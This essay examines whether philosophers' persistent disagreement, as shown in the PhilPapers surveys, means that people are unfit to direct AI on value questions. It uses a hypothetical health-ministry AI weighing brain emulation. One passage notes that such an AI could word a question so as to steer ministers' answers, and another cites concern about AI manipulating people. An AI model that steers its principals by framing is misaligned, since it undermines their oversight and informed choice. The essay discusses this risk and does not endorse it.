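# Disagreement among professional philosophers as evidence about human philosophical competence

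## The argument from philosophers' disagreement to human competence

Professional philosophers disagree about most of the central questions of their subject, including whether there are moral truths, what makes an action right, and what makes someone the same person over time. Two surveys of the profession, eleven years apart, showed little movement toward agreement. Some writers conclude that human beings are bad at philosophy. A few go further and argue that people should therefore not be trusted with the questions about value that advanced artificial intelligence will raise. That last conclusion depends on several inferences from the surveys, some much better supported than others.

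### A question for a health ministry

Suppose a government uses an AI system to run its health service. The system books operations, buys drugs and writes treatment rules, and it asks ministers about anything it has no authority to decide. It then works out a procedure for patients who are about to die. A scanner records the patient's brain in complete detail and destroys it in doing so, and a computer then runs an emulation, a program that reproduces how that brain works. The emulation remembers the patient's childhood, recognizes the patient's children and reports that it feels well. The system asks the government whether it may replace dying patients with such emulations.

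The answer depends on whether a person survives the process. If the patient wakes up inside the computer, the health service has a treatment for almost every fatal disease, and withholding it would be a terrible wrong. But the service is ending lives early if the patient dies in the scanner and a new being starts up with the patient's memories, and the grateful messages that families receive come from somebody else. More engineering will not settle the question, because even if engineers compare the emulation with the original brain as closely as they like and ministers are certain that it is conscious, they still won't know whether it is the patient.

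Philosophers still debate whether a person could survive mind uploading. On a psychological view of personal identity, a person lasts as long as the right memories, character and plans carry on, which favors survival. On a biological view, a person is a living organism, and this organism is dead. Others think identity is a further fact beyond any continuity of body or mind. In *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, Gäb (2023) asks whether a person could outlive the body in this way. David Bourget and David Chalmers included the question in their 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, with the options "survival or death" (PhilPeople, *Survey questions*). Of those who answered, 54% chose death and about 28% chose survival.

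The government in this story is a human principal, meaning a person or body whose instructions or approval an AI system acts on. A company or a single user can also be one. The AI industry already uses the word this way. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, counts itself, the operators who build products on its models and the end users as Claude's "principals", and the news site The Decoder explains the word as the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh. The system has asked its principal a value question, meaning a question about what is good, right or owed to whom, or one whose answer decides such a matter. Whether an emulation is the same person as the patient counts as a value question, even though it sounds purely metaphysical, because the answer decides what the health service owes to the dying.

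A patient's body, memories and character have always stopped at roughly the same time, so laws about death have worked well enough without specifying which of them matters. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that one of philosophy's main jobs is to extend concepts from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones, and he expects a world transformed by AI to produce a great many unfamiliar cases. Some will come from new technology, such as brain emulation. Others will arise when people delegate decisions to AI. A system that acts for a government has to apply words like "harm" and "consent" to situations the rules' writers never considered, and it must either guess how the words apply or ask someone.

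The system can often just ask humans, as Carlsmith says, but this can fail. There may be no time, the case may be too complicated for a human to follow, or the wording of the question may determine the answer. In the ministry example, ministers approve if the system tells them that the patient "moves to a new body", but refuse if it tells them that the scanner destroys the patient and a computer starts a copy. Both descriptions fit the facts, and the system can predict how ministers will respond to each.

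### Ethical theories and the standing of ethics

Ministers who agreed about survival could still disagree about what to do. Consequentialism is the view that the right action is the one with the best results. A consequentialist who cares about how much happy life there is might approve of the emulations even if the patients die, since a happy life goes on either way. Deontology is the view that some duties and prohibitions hold whatever the results. A deontologist who thinks that the scanner kills will not accept that the happy emulation justifies the killing, and will ask whether the patient's consent matters. Virtue ethics starts from character, so a virtue ethicist asks what a compassionate and honest person would do in the ministry's place, and might worry most about what the service tells the families.

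Philosophers also disagree about whether there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. Moral realists say there are, and moral anti-realists deny it. The dispute affects what it could mean to be bad at ethics. If realism is true, a whole country can be wrong about what it owes the dying, just as it can be wrong about the age of the Earth. An anti-realist thinks there is no such fact to get wrong, though a government can still contradict itself or adopt a policy that its own citizens would reject after thinking it over. Carlsmith wants to leave this open, so his target for AI is philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, whether or not it is also correct in some absolute sense. Moral anti-realism would not solve the ministry's problem, however, because whether the patient survives is not itself a moral question, even though moral questions depend on it.

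### The four steps

The argument from disagreement to the unfitness of human principals runs as follows.

1. Trained philosophers disagree persistently about such questions.
2. This shows that their methods do not reliably find the answers.
3. The people who would direct AI are no better at it.
4. So they cannot be trusted to settle these questions, even with AI to inform them.

The argument combines two bodies of writing. Its first half comes from work on skepticism about philosophy, which Beebee (2018), in *Philosophical Scepticism and the Aims of Philosophy*, defines as the view that philosophers do not and cannot know many of the substantive claims they make. Brennan (2010), in *Scepticism about philosophy*, considers someone who has no opinion on most philosophical issues and who wants to hold true beliefs as much as to avoid false ones. Brennan argues that this person has no good grounds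 for taking up philosophy, because doing so will more likely than not lead to false belief.

In AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI from doing great harm, the worry comes mainly from Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and cryptocurrency. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai argued that a good long-term future seems to require right answers to many philosophical questions that humans find hard. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai complained that almost nobody else was interested. Dai was still raising the worry in a 2026 interview with the research organization Forethought.

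The AI version poses a harder practical problem than Brennan's. Brennan's agnostic can give up philosophy and lose little, but the ministry cannot avoid choosing, because refusing the procedure is also a policy. If emulation does preserve people, refusing it lets them die.

Each step in the argument needs its own kind of support. The natural evidence that philosophers disagree persistently is a survey, preferably a repeated one. But a survey of live issues will make the field look more divided than it is, because once philosophers settle a question, they stop arguing about it and it no longer seems worth asking them. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), gives some plausible examples of settled matters. One is that logical positivism, the once-popular doctrine that a statement has no meaning unless logic or observation could verify it, is false. Another is that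 average utilitarianism, which would have us maximize average happiness per person, is not the right moral theory.

Inferring unreliable methods from disagreement requires epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief. Where philosophers split among incompatible answers and no answer has a majority, most of them are wrong. It is less clear whether their methods are to blame, because any subject looks bad if judged only by its hardest open problems. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) summarizes the philosopher Timothy Williamson as holding that philosophy, like mathematics, is a science but not a natural one. Someone who accepts this can say that a dispute over emulation discredits philosophy no more than an unproved conjecture discredits mathematics. But mathematicians mostly agree about what would settle a conjecture, which weakens the comparison.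 Beebee, replying to Williamson on thought experiments, points out that two philosophers with opposite verdicts on an imagined case often have no agreed way to resolve their disagreement.

Disagreement among philosophers is not evidence about the people directing AI, so it can't support the claim that those people are no better at philosophy. That claim may look like the safest of the four because amateurs seldom outdo professionals, but only experiments can show whether training in philosophy improves anyone's judgment, and in what respects. Some amateurs may also have an advantage. One commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* argues that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, and that running a company does more to clear up philosophical confusion than thinking hard in isolation. By that standard, a minister who has managed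 hospitals might be better placed than a professor. When Wei Dai asked which philosophical questions such work was supposed to clarify, the commenter cited gains in practical decision-making and in understanding one's own values. Those gains are useful, but they fall far short of knowing whether the patient survives the scanner.

The conclusion raises political questions about who has the power to approve the procedure, what they want from it, and whether anyone can stop them later. The most obvious doubt is that many philosophical mistakes are survivable. Carlsmith observes that people make them all the time, and that an error threatens the whole future only if it sends civilization down the wrong path more or less permanently. If emulation is death, a health service that emulates forty patients and then changes its mind has killed forty people, but a government that emulates its entire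 population has left nobody to change course. Carlsmith does not think that mistakes about every philosophical question are survivable. The essay's longest example is manipulation. If AI systems far better than humans at predicting human reactions had a poor grasp of where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, the damage could be widespread and lasting.

### Three parts of philosophical competence

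The phrase "no better at it" in the third step is ambiguous because philosophical competence consists of several abilities, and a person can have any one of them without much of the others. It includes reaching true or well-supported answers to philosophical questions and telling good arguments from merely persuasive ones. For anyone who has to act before those questions are settled, it also includes acting sensibly while unsure.

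Disagreement among philosophers is evidence about how well people find answers. Whoever is right about emulation, many able and well-informed people have looked for the answer and missed it. Ministers might still recognize the answer, or a good argument for it, if an AI system showed it to them. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that people are generally better at recognizing good philosophy than at producing it, and that it is easier, for example, to see that the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit did very good work than to match it. Beebee's skepticism also leaves some room for this, because it applies to substantive theses about how things are, not to knowledge of what follows from what or which positions are compatible. A minister relies on this more modest kind of knowledge when following a proof that the government's rules on brain death contradict its proposed rules on emulation.

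How far this ability extends is uncertain. A Forethought interview on handing important decisions to AI discusses whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, given how hard it is to evaluate work above one's own level. A system that can build good arguments can presumably also build bad ones that are just as persuasive. Wei Dai wants AI systems to be able to distinguish the two, but expects this to require progress in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how philosophical reasoning works. If that is right, ministers would be relying on a tool whose design itself depends on progress on a hard philosophical problem.

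Survey data provides the least evidence about one part of philosophical competence, which is acting sensibly while unsure. Suppose a patient with two weeks to live thinks there is a one in ten chance that people survive emulation, and would expect thirty more years if they do. Counting only years of life, the patient stands to gain three years on average and to lose two weeks at most. A healthy thirty-year-old with the same doubts should decline the procedure. Neither needs to know the right theory of personal identity to decide. A ministry could write a defensible rule on this basis, offering the procedure only to people who are close to death, ask for it, and have been told plainly that philosophers disagree about whether it works. A deontologist would object that years of life are not the only thing to count when the procedure may be killing patients.

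Even so, people can want to be risk-averse without knowing how, as Wei Dai notes in the discussion under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. The ministry has this problem. Waiting would lose lives if emulation preserves people, and going ahead would lose lives if it does not, so the careful choice depends partly on whether emulation preserves people, which is the question ministers hoped to put off.

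## What the PhilPapers surveys found

Most of what we know about how much professional philosophers disagree comes from two surveys by David Bourget and David Chalmers, the directors of PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research. They ran the first in November 2009 and the second in autumn 2020. PhilPapers still lists the second as its most recent, so the newest figures are six years old. Respondents answered the 2020 survey's questions about conscious machines two years before ChatGPT came out.

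### Who answered, and what they could answer

For the first survey, reported in *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2013), Bourget and Chalmers invited all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading philosophy departments, and 931 (47%) completed it. They chose 89 of the departments for their scores in the Philosophical Gourmet Report, a ranking of graduate programs in English-speaking countries, and the other ten for comparable strength in analytic philosophy, the style that dominates English-speaking universities and emphasizes explicit argument and precise definition. The survey had thirty questions, each a short label with two to four options, such as "God: theism or atheism?"

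The 2020 survey had a much larger target group of 7,685 philosophers. Of these, 6,112 had regular posts in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom or the United States, and the other 1,573 worked elsewhere and had published in English. In total, 1,785 people (23%) completed the survey. It had grown to 100 questions, 40 of which went to everyone. According to PhilPeople, each of the other 60 went to a random sixth of participants, so each person was assigned ten of them. Participants could choose to answer more, and 925 people answered all 100. About 1,100 people saw a typical extra question, but only about 300 of them had been assigned it.

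Respondents could "accept" a view or "lean toward" it, and the published percentages add the two together, which hides much of their hesitation. In 2009, 73% endorsed atheism, and most of these (62% of all respondents) accepted it outright. Respondents were much less committed to the main ethical theories. Deontology got 26% (10% accepted it outright), consequentialism 24% (10%) and virtue ethics 18% (6%). Roughly three in four respondents did not accept any single one of these theories outright.

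Some respondents endorsed more than one answer, so the 2020 results are reported as both inclusive figures, the share who endorsed an answer, and exclusive figures, the share who endorsed only that answer. The difference is large in ethics. Virtue ethics has an inclusive figure of 37.0% and an exclusive figure of 25.0%, because many of its supporters also endorsed consequentialism or deontology. A respondent might think, for instance, that governments should consider results and that friends should consider character. About 15% of respondents combined theories, and another 31 people wrote in "pluralism".

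Answers of "other" are easy to misread as dissent. In 2009 they made up 32% of the answers on ethical theory. The largest group, 8.4% of all respondents, accepted more than one theory. Another 5.2% were undecided, 4.0% held an intermediate view, 3.5% preferred a theory not on the list, 3.3% did not know the issue well enough and 2.7% rejected all three theories. On Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, 47% answered "other", and half of them said they were not familiar with the puzzle. The main 2020 figures exclude anyone who skipped a question or said they were unfamiliar with it, which raises the percentages a little. For example, the 54% who called mind uploading death were 49% of everyone who saw the question.

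### The answers on value

Hedonists about well-being think a life goes well to the extent that it feels good, while desire theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person living it gets what they want. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Moral generalists think morality rests on general principles. Particularists doubt this, because a feature that counts in favor of an act in one case may count against it in another.

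In the trolley case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, someone can save the five only by pushing a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Non-skeptical realism about the external world is the view that a world exists outside our minds and that we can know about it.

The table gives 2020 results. The figures are inclusive except for normative ethics, and most of the remaining respondents gave an "other" answer.

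| Question | Most popular answer | Other listed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Metaethics | Moral realism 62.1% | Moral anti-realism 26.1% |
| Normative ethics (exclusive) | Virtue ethics 25.0% | Consequentialism 21.4%, deontology 19.7% |
| Well-being | Objective list 53.2% | Desire satisfaction 18.6%, hedonism 12.7% |
| Moral principles | Generalism 54.6% | Particularism 33.7% |
| Mind uploading | Death 54.2% | Survival 27.5% |
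| Some future AI systems conscious | Yes 39.2% | No 26.8% |
| Eating animals and animal products | Both permissible 48.0% | Only products permissible 26.5%, neither 18.4% |
| Trolley case | Switch 63.4% | Don't switch 13.3% |
| Footbridge case | Don't push 56.0% | Push 22.0% |
| Human genetic engineering | Permissible 64.2% | Impermissible 19.5% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible 75.1% | Permissible 17.7% |
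| First-trimester abortion | Permissible 81.7% | Impermissible 13.1% |
| External world | Non-skeptical realism 79.5% | Idealism 6.6%, skepticism 5.4% |

Respondents split almost evenly among the three theories in normative ethics. Two randomly chosen respondents who each endorsed exactly one theory would agree 34% of the time, barely more than the 33% expected if each had picked a theory at random. The corresponding figures are 58% for moral realism versus anti-realism (where random picks would give 50%) and 76% for abortion.

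Only 27.5% said that people survive mind uploading, although the most popular theory of personal identity, at 44%, was the psychological view, which favors survival. This may be partly because the survey asked only about a "brain replaced by digital emulation", without adding that the emulation is conscious. Anyone who thinks that computers cannot have experiences will call uploading death whatever their theory of identity. So the 54% figure for death may overstate the opposition to the health ministry's procedure, since the ministers in that story were certain that the emulation was conscious.

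Respondents also answered a related question about whether some members of each of ten groups are conscious. Nearly all said yes for adult humans, though two said no. The share saying yes was 89% for cats and 65% for fish. For flies, 35% said yes and 38% said no. Only 3% thought any AI system of 2020 was conscious. For future AI systems, about a third said neither yes nor no, which was more than said no. Many philosophers seem not to have had a view, so calling this a disagreement could be misleading.

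### Verdicts and theories

The 2020 results partly support the idea that philosophers agree about what to do while disagreeing about why. Five of the two-way questions asked whether some act is right or permissible (abortion, capital punishment, genetic engineering, and the trolley and footbridge cases), and the leading answer averaged 68%. Five others, on moral theory, asked whether there are moral truths, whether moral judgments can be true or false, whether judging an act right necessarily motivates a person, whether morality rests on general principles, and whether "ought" implies "can". On these, the leading answer averaged 58%. Excluding "other" answers raises the averages to 80% and 66%, which widens the gap.

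Ten questions is a small sample, and including a few awkward cases would shrink the difference. Whether to eat meat is a very practical moral question, since most people face it every day, yet respondents divided 48% to 45% on whether it is permissible. They preferred socialism to capitalism by 53% to 30%, and were about as divided on mind uploading.

The agreement on abortion can also probably be explained without special moral insight. Theists were much less likely than other respondents to call abortion permissible (a correlation of −0.65), and only 19% of respondents were theists. A profession with more religious believers would presumably have produced a different figure after reading the same arguments.

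Another reason to expect verdicts to divide people less than theories is that moral philosophers test their theories against cases, and tend to revise or abandon a theory that gives what they think is the wrong answer. Rival theories therefore come to agree on the cases that everybody already had opinions about. Few people had firm opinions about brain emulation, so this gives little reason to expect agreement about it.

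### What the specialists think

Most respondents to any given question specialize in something else, and specialists might agree more. In 2009, the answers of specialists and non-specialists differed by 9 percentage points on average, after Bourget and Chalmers removed the "other" answers. The next table gives some of the larger or more relevant differences from 2020, calculated the same way.

| Specialty | Answer | Specialists | Everyone else |
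|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of religion | God exists | 78% | 17% |
| Decision theory | Take one box in Newcomb's problem | 23% | 46% |
| Normative ethics | Moral generalism | 76% | 59% |
| Normative ethics | Push the man off the footbridge | 24% | 29% |
| Applied ethics | Eating meat is permissible | 41% | 55% |
| Philosophy of mind | People survive mind uploading | 39% | 32% |
| Metaphysics | Psychological view of personal identity | 52% | 62% |
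| Epistemology | Contextualism about knowledge claims | 50% | 71% |
| Logic | Classical logic | 54% | 73% |

Specialists are more united than other philosophers on some of these questions. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave the second box. Decision theorists favor taking both boxes by more than three to one, while other philosophers are almost evenly divided. But logicians are much less sure of classical logic than other philosophers are. Epistemologists are evenly divided on contextualism, the view that what it takes for "she knows" to be true varies with the conversation, while other philosophers favor it by a wide margin. Specialists' views on moral realism did not differ significantly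 from those of other philosophers.

Expert guidance to a ministry on emulation might depend on which specialists it consulted. Philosophers of mind are somewhat more inclined than others to say that people survive uploading. Metaphysicians, who study personal identity, are less inclined than others to hold the psychological view, the theory that best supports survival. Specialists were also more likely to reject the options offered. In 2009 they did so 15.4% of the time, compared with 12.2% for non-specialists, and on personal identity specialists did so 22.7% of the time. Perhaps they saw possibilities that the survey had left out, or were less willing to give a brief answer about their own subject.

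Specialists' answers may deserve less extra weight in philosophy than in climate science. The standard example is the philosophy of religion, where nearly four in five specialists who took a side are theists. They have thought harder than anyone about the arguments for God's existence, so their theism might suggest that the arguments are better than outsiders suppose. But people who already believe in God have much more reason to take up the subject, which could make most specialists theists even if the arguments never changed anyone's mind.

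Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge that their data cannot separate the effect of views on specialty from the effect of specialty on views. Which effect is stronger surely differs between fields. Few people probably enter decision theory because they already favor taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so the specialists' view there more likely comes from studying the subject. They may have learned the right answer or just adopted the prevailing view in their field. The sample is also small, since only 31 of the 931 respondents in 2009 were decision theorists.

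### Philosophers' guesses about each other

Alongside the 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers ran a metasurvey in which philosophers guessed how their colleagues would answer. The 216 participants from the target departments did badly, with the average guess off by about 15 percentage points when "other" answers were left out. On a two-way question, that is like expecting an even split when the true split is 65 to 35.

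Respondents mostly erred by underestimating how much their colleagues agree. They expected 53% to be moral realists, but 67% were. They expected 71% to divert the trolley, but 90% would. The most striking case may be the analytic–synthetic distinction, between sentences that are true because of their meaning ("all bachelors are unmarried") and sentences whose truth also depends on how the world is. Respondents expected an even split, perhaps because of W. V. Quine's famous attack on the distinction, but 71% accept it. In sixteen of the thirty questions, they correctly named the majority view but underestimated its support by between 4 and 21 points. In four, they named the wrong view as the leader, including in ethical theory, where they expected consequentialism to come first but deontology did.

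Respondents slightly underestimated support for their own views, by 2.5 points on average, although one might expect people to exaggerate it.

These results are a good reason to rely on survey figures, rather than philosophers' impressions, to establish how much the profession disagrees. A philosopher who reports from experience that it is hopelessly divided is likely to be overstating the case. The results don't show whether philosophers are good at philosophy, since knowing what colleagues think is a different skill. Respondents also made one error in the other direction, greatly underestimating how many colleagues would answer "other", so they missed a good deal of discontent with the questions themselves. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* suggests that this was more a mistake about how people fill in surveys than about what they think. Nobody has repeated the exercise. *PhilPapers Survey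 2020* (2020), the planning document for the second survey, explains that it would be less interesting now that the first results were well known.

### Volunteers and enthusiasts

Fewer than a quarter of the philosophers invited in 2020 finished the survey, and they were not a random sample. Philosophers who publish mainly in metaphysics and epistemology were overrepresented by about half. Women were underrepresented, at 77% of their proportional share, as were people who work on particular philosophical traditions, such as continental or Asian philosophy, at about half of theirs.

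Bourget and Chalmers knew the publications of almost everyone they had invited and could usually guess gender from first names, so they reweighted the answers to match the whole population. Reweighting made little difference. Support for moral realism fell by two percentage points, support for virtue ethics rose by two and support for consequentialism fell by one. Only two answers moved by more than five points. The larger change was in the share of philosophers who think true contradictions are impossible, which fell from 54% to 45%.

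A separate bias affects the 60 extra questions, because people who volunteer to answer fifty more questions about philosophy are unusual even among philosophers. Bourget and Chalmers call this enthusiast bias. To remove it, they looked only at respondents who had the question on their compulsory list. On most questions this again changed little. For example, the share who said uploading is death went from 49% to 52%. One of the larger changes was on whether respondents would choose immortality. Among everyone who saw the question, 43% said yes and 40% said no, but among those who had to answer it, 37% said yes and 44% said no.

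Reweighting can only correct for characteristics the researchers know about. If a philosopher declines the invitation because multiple-choice philosophy seems absurd, adjusting for gender or specialty will not recover that opinion. In *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, Bourget and Chalmers say that the first survey's 47% response rate allows reasonable inferences about the target group, with some risk of selection bias. The risk is greater for the second survey, which had a 23% response rate. But only a very strong bias could make a consensus on ethical theory look like the even split in the results.

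The makeup of the target group matters more. In 2020, 80% of respondents called themselves analytic philosophers and 56% worked in the United States. According to the planning document, the organizers lacked reliable lists of philosophers outside the English-speaking profession and thought many other traditions were too different for the same questions to make sense. The results are therefore evidence about one large and fairly cohesive community. Its members read the same journals and often had the same teachers, so they probably disagree less than philosophers worldwide do.

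Signs of this appear even within the survey. At the hundred departments most like those of 2009, 12.5% of respondents were theists, against 19% in the full sample. A narrow population is a fairly harmless defect in an argument that philosophers disagree, because a wider one would most likely be more divided. It is a more serious problem for anyone who cites the 75% against capital punishment as the view of philosophers in general.

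### The choice of questions

Many respondents complained about the answer options. Bourget and Chalmers accept in *Editors' thoughts* that the options often failed to cover every position and that a person could consistently hold several of them. The 2020 survey let people combine answers or write in their own, but the editors admit that not everybody noticed. The short labels can also hide disagreement, since two people who choose "moral realism" may mean quite different things by it, or create apparent disagreement, since two who choose opposite labels may differ mainly over a word. The editors concede, for instance, that answers on whether gender is social partly reflect how people define "gender".

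*Where the Light Is Better*, an essay in the magazine The Point that is critical of the survey, makes a deeper version of the complaint about ethics. It draws on Martha Nussbaum and Iris Murdoch, for whom ethics is more a matter of perceiving a situation well than of deciding between options. On this view, most of the moral work lies in noticing what is at stake, and someone who ticks "don't push" has skipped it. If Nussbaum and Murdoch are right, the survey measures allegiance to theories and leaves out something that good moral thinkers may share. That is a fair point about philosophers' moral abilities, but it carries less weight for people who have to approve or refuse a procedure, since they must choose between options however perceptive they are.

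As noted in the first section, any survey of live issues will make a field look more divided than it is. The planning document gives some idea of the size of this effect here. The organizers wanted questions that covered many areas, worked in a multiple-choice format and were familiar to at least half of the people they asked. Although they did not set out to find disputes, a multiple-choice question needs at least two answers that a philosopher might seriously give, which excludes most of what philosophers agree on. The long list of candidates in *PhilPapers Survey 2020* includes euthanasia, infanticide, imprisonment and the sale of bodily organs, all of which the organizers left out of the survey. The list does not include whether slavery is wrong. Philosophers would agree about that almost unanimously, so the organizers would have learned nothing by asking.

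The hundred questions are therefore not a random sample of philosophy, and the surveys cannot show what proportion of all philosophical questions philosophers disagree about. This weakens the general claim that philosophers cannot agree on anything. It weakens the first step of the argument about human principals much less, because that step needs disagreement only on questions an AI system would have reason to ask them. A system would ask a government about cases where the answer is in doubt, such as whether the dying survive emulation or whether a new kind of machine can suffer, and is unlikely to ask whether slavery is wrong. On the survey questions closest to those doubtful cases, no answer got much more than half of the votes.

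## Whether philosophy converges on answers

Philosophers can be evenly divided on a question because they have only recently begun to study it, or because they have failed to settle it for centuries. The 2020 figures on emulation would look the same in either case. The argument about human principals starts from the claim that philosophers disagree persistently, so it needs evidence about how their opinions change over time.

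### Chalmers' thesis

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), Chalmers takes it as obvious that philosophy makes some progress and asks why it doesn't make more. His central thesis is that there has been no "large collective convergence to the truth" on philosophy's big questions, such as how mind and body are related, whether we have free will, and what the fundamental principles of morality are.

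Chalmers defines a field's big questions at a given time as the ones its members then consider big. Convergence on an answer is the increase in agreement on it between the start and end of a period, and he measures it for whichever answer leads at the end. He counts only questions that were big at the start, which avoids some of the bias that comes from surveying live issues. He calls convergence large if it matches what the hard sciences (mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology) achieved on their own big questions over the same period. This standard is demanding, and it leaves out psychology and the social sciences, so philosophy could fall short of it and still converge as much as economics.

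The argument for the thesis has two premises. The empirical premise is that philosophers have not converged on their big questions as much as scientists have on theirs. The bridging premise is that, if so, philosophers have not converged on the truth as much either. The bridging premise would be false if scientists had all come to agree on falsehoods while philosophers moved toward true answers, because philosophers would then have less agreement but more truth. Chalmers thinks the premise holds as long as agreement in science is at least as likely to be correct as agreement in philosophy. Because most scientific theories turn out to be wrong in some detail, he would pose each question as a choice among a few broad options, so that a slightly wrong theory can still count as the right answer.

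There is less evidence for the empirical premise. Chalmers picks out eight questions from the 2009 survey that were certainly big questions in the past, and an answer got more than 60% on only two of them, God and the external world. But one survey measures disagreement at only one time. Chalmers says that a proper test would need surveys of philosophers from 1909, 1809 and so on, and matching surveys of mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. He predicts that philosophers would show much less convergence, which is plausible, but nobody has the data to check.

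### Putting a number on agreement

Comparing fields also requires a measure of how much a group agrees. Chalmers leaves the choice open but suggests Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic from content analysis, where researchers use it to check whether different people classify the same texts in the same way. It compares how often people disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

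Complete agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. Suppose four philosophers answer three questions twice, some decades apart.

| Question | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Would a person survive emulation? | 2 yes, 2 no | 1 yes, 3 no |
| Are there moral truths? | 2 yes, 2 no | 3 yes, 1 no |
| Do we have free will? | 2 yes, 2 no | 4 yes |

Four people make six pairs, so three questions give 18 pairs of answers. In the first survey, 12 of the 18 pairs disagree (67%). The standard way to find the rate of disagreement expected by chance is to pool all twelve answers and calculate how often two drawn at random would differ. With six yeses and six noes, 36 of the 66 possible pairs differ (55%). Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.67/0.55 = −0.22, which means slightly less agreement than expected by chance. In the second survey, 6 of the 18 pairs disagree (33%). The pool of eight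 yeses and four noes gives an expected rate of 48%, so alpha rises to 0.31, which means the four philosophers have converged.

Chalmers suggests that it may help to count negative values as zero and square the rest, which would put the second survey at about 0.10. Squaring gives more weight to gains near unanimity, so a rise from 0.7 to 0.9 counts four times as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.3. This matters for one objection to his thesis, that scientists might show less convergence than philosophers because they start out agreeing more. Squaring gives relatively higher scores to fields whose disputes end with nearly everyone on one side.

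When the questions are unrelated, alpha has the drawback of depending on how they are worded. If the first question were "Would emulation kill a person?", nobody's opinion would change, but the three noes in the second survey would become yeses. The pool would then hold ten yeses and two noes, expected disagreement would fall to 30%, and alpha would drop from 0.31 to −0.10. Treating chance as a coin toss on each question avoids this and gives −0.33 for the first survey and 0.33 for the second, whatever the wording. So a claim that one field agrees more than another could depend on a technical choice like this one, at least when the difference is small.

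### Changes from 2009 to 2020

The best data come from the thirty questions that Bourget and Chalmers asked in both 2009 and 2020. To compare the two surveys, they used only the exclusive figures and, for 2020, only the 648 respondents from 100 departments like those in the first survey.

They measured change by "swing", which is the change in an answer's relative strength. Relative strength is the percentage who endorsed the answer minus the average percentage across all the answers to that question. If 50% endorse one view and 30% its rival, the average is 40% and the leading view has a relative strength of 10. If the figures later fall to 48% and 24%, the average is 36% and the relative strength is 12, so the swing is 2 points toward the leading view even though its share fell. They needed this correction because the 2020 survey made it easier to combine answers, which lowered the percentage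 who endorsed a view exclusively, and did so for many views at once. On a two-way question, the swing is half the change in the gap between the two sides.

The ten largest swings involved nine questions.

| Question | Swing in points | Answer that led in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the standard for "knowing" vary with the conversation? | 7.5 away from "no" (and 5.1 toward "yes") | Gained |
| Is classical logic correct? | 6.7 toward non-classical logic | Lost ground |
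| Does judging an act right necessarily motivate? | 4.4 toward "no" | Lost the lead |
| Is there knowledge that does not rest on experience? | 4.3 toward "yes" | Gained |
| Are laws of nature just regularities? | 4.3 toward "yes" | Lost ground |
| Is free will compatible with determinism? | 3.5 toward "yes" | Gained |
| Is truth correspondence to the facts? | 3.4 away from "yes" | Lost ground |
| Is aesthetic value objective? | 3.4 toward "no" | Lost the lead |
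| Should one divert the trolley? | 3.1 toward "no" | Lost ground |

Opinion moved toward the previously leading answer on only three of the nine questions. The lead changed on two, but the new leaders were ahead by only about four points on motivation and one on aesthetic value, so philosophers were about as divided as before. Support for each answer on moral realism, ethical theory and personal identity changed by no more than about three points.

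Bourget and Chalmers also looked at people who answered both surveys. Most swings in this group were under 2 points, which they take to support the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds. This support is limited because a swing is a net figure. If fifty people had become moral realists and another fifty had stopped being realists, the swing would be zero. The largest swing was 5.9 points toward not diverting the trolley. In ethical theory, consequentialism lost about 4 points and virtue ethics gained a similar amount. Some of the change across departments came from new hires. For example, belief in knowledge that does not rest on experience grew across the departments but fell slightly among the people who answered twice.

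Eleven years is long enough to rule out a rapid move toward consensus on any of the thirty questions, but not a slow one. A steady swing of 4 points every eleven years would take a two-way question from an even split to 90% against 10% in 110 years, and nobody could tell the first eleven years of that trend from random drift. Sampling error alone could produce swings of 3 or 4 points between samples of 931 and 648 people, so several of the smaller swings in the table may not reflect any change in opinion.

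### Hilbert's problems and Russell's

Following a suggestion from Jeremy Goodman, Chalmers compared progress on the 23 problems that the mathematician David Hilbert set out in 1900 for the coming century with progress on the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 introduction to philosophy, *The Problems of Philosophy*. Mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved another seven. Philosophers had not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's problems, and had come close on almost none.

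Hilbert's third problem was whether any solid with flat faces can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into any other of the same volume. Max Dehn proved in 1900 that this is not always possible, and mathematicians have agreed ever since. Russell asked how we can know that a table exists when nobody is looking at it, whether there are universals such as whiteness as well as white things, and what truth is. In the 2020 survey, about 80% of philosophers were non-skeptical realists about the external world, which is close to a consensus on one version of the table question. But the survey also asked for the best reply to someone who doubts the external world, and the most popular of the six replies got only 23%. On abstract objects, a question closely related to the one about universals, respondents split 42% to 38%. About half thought truth was correspondence to the facts.

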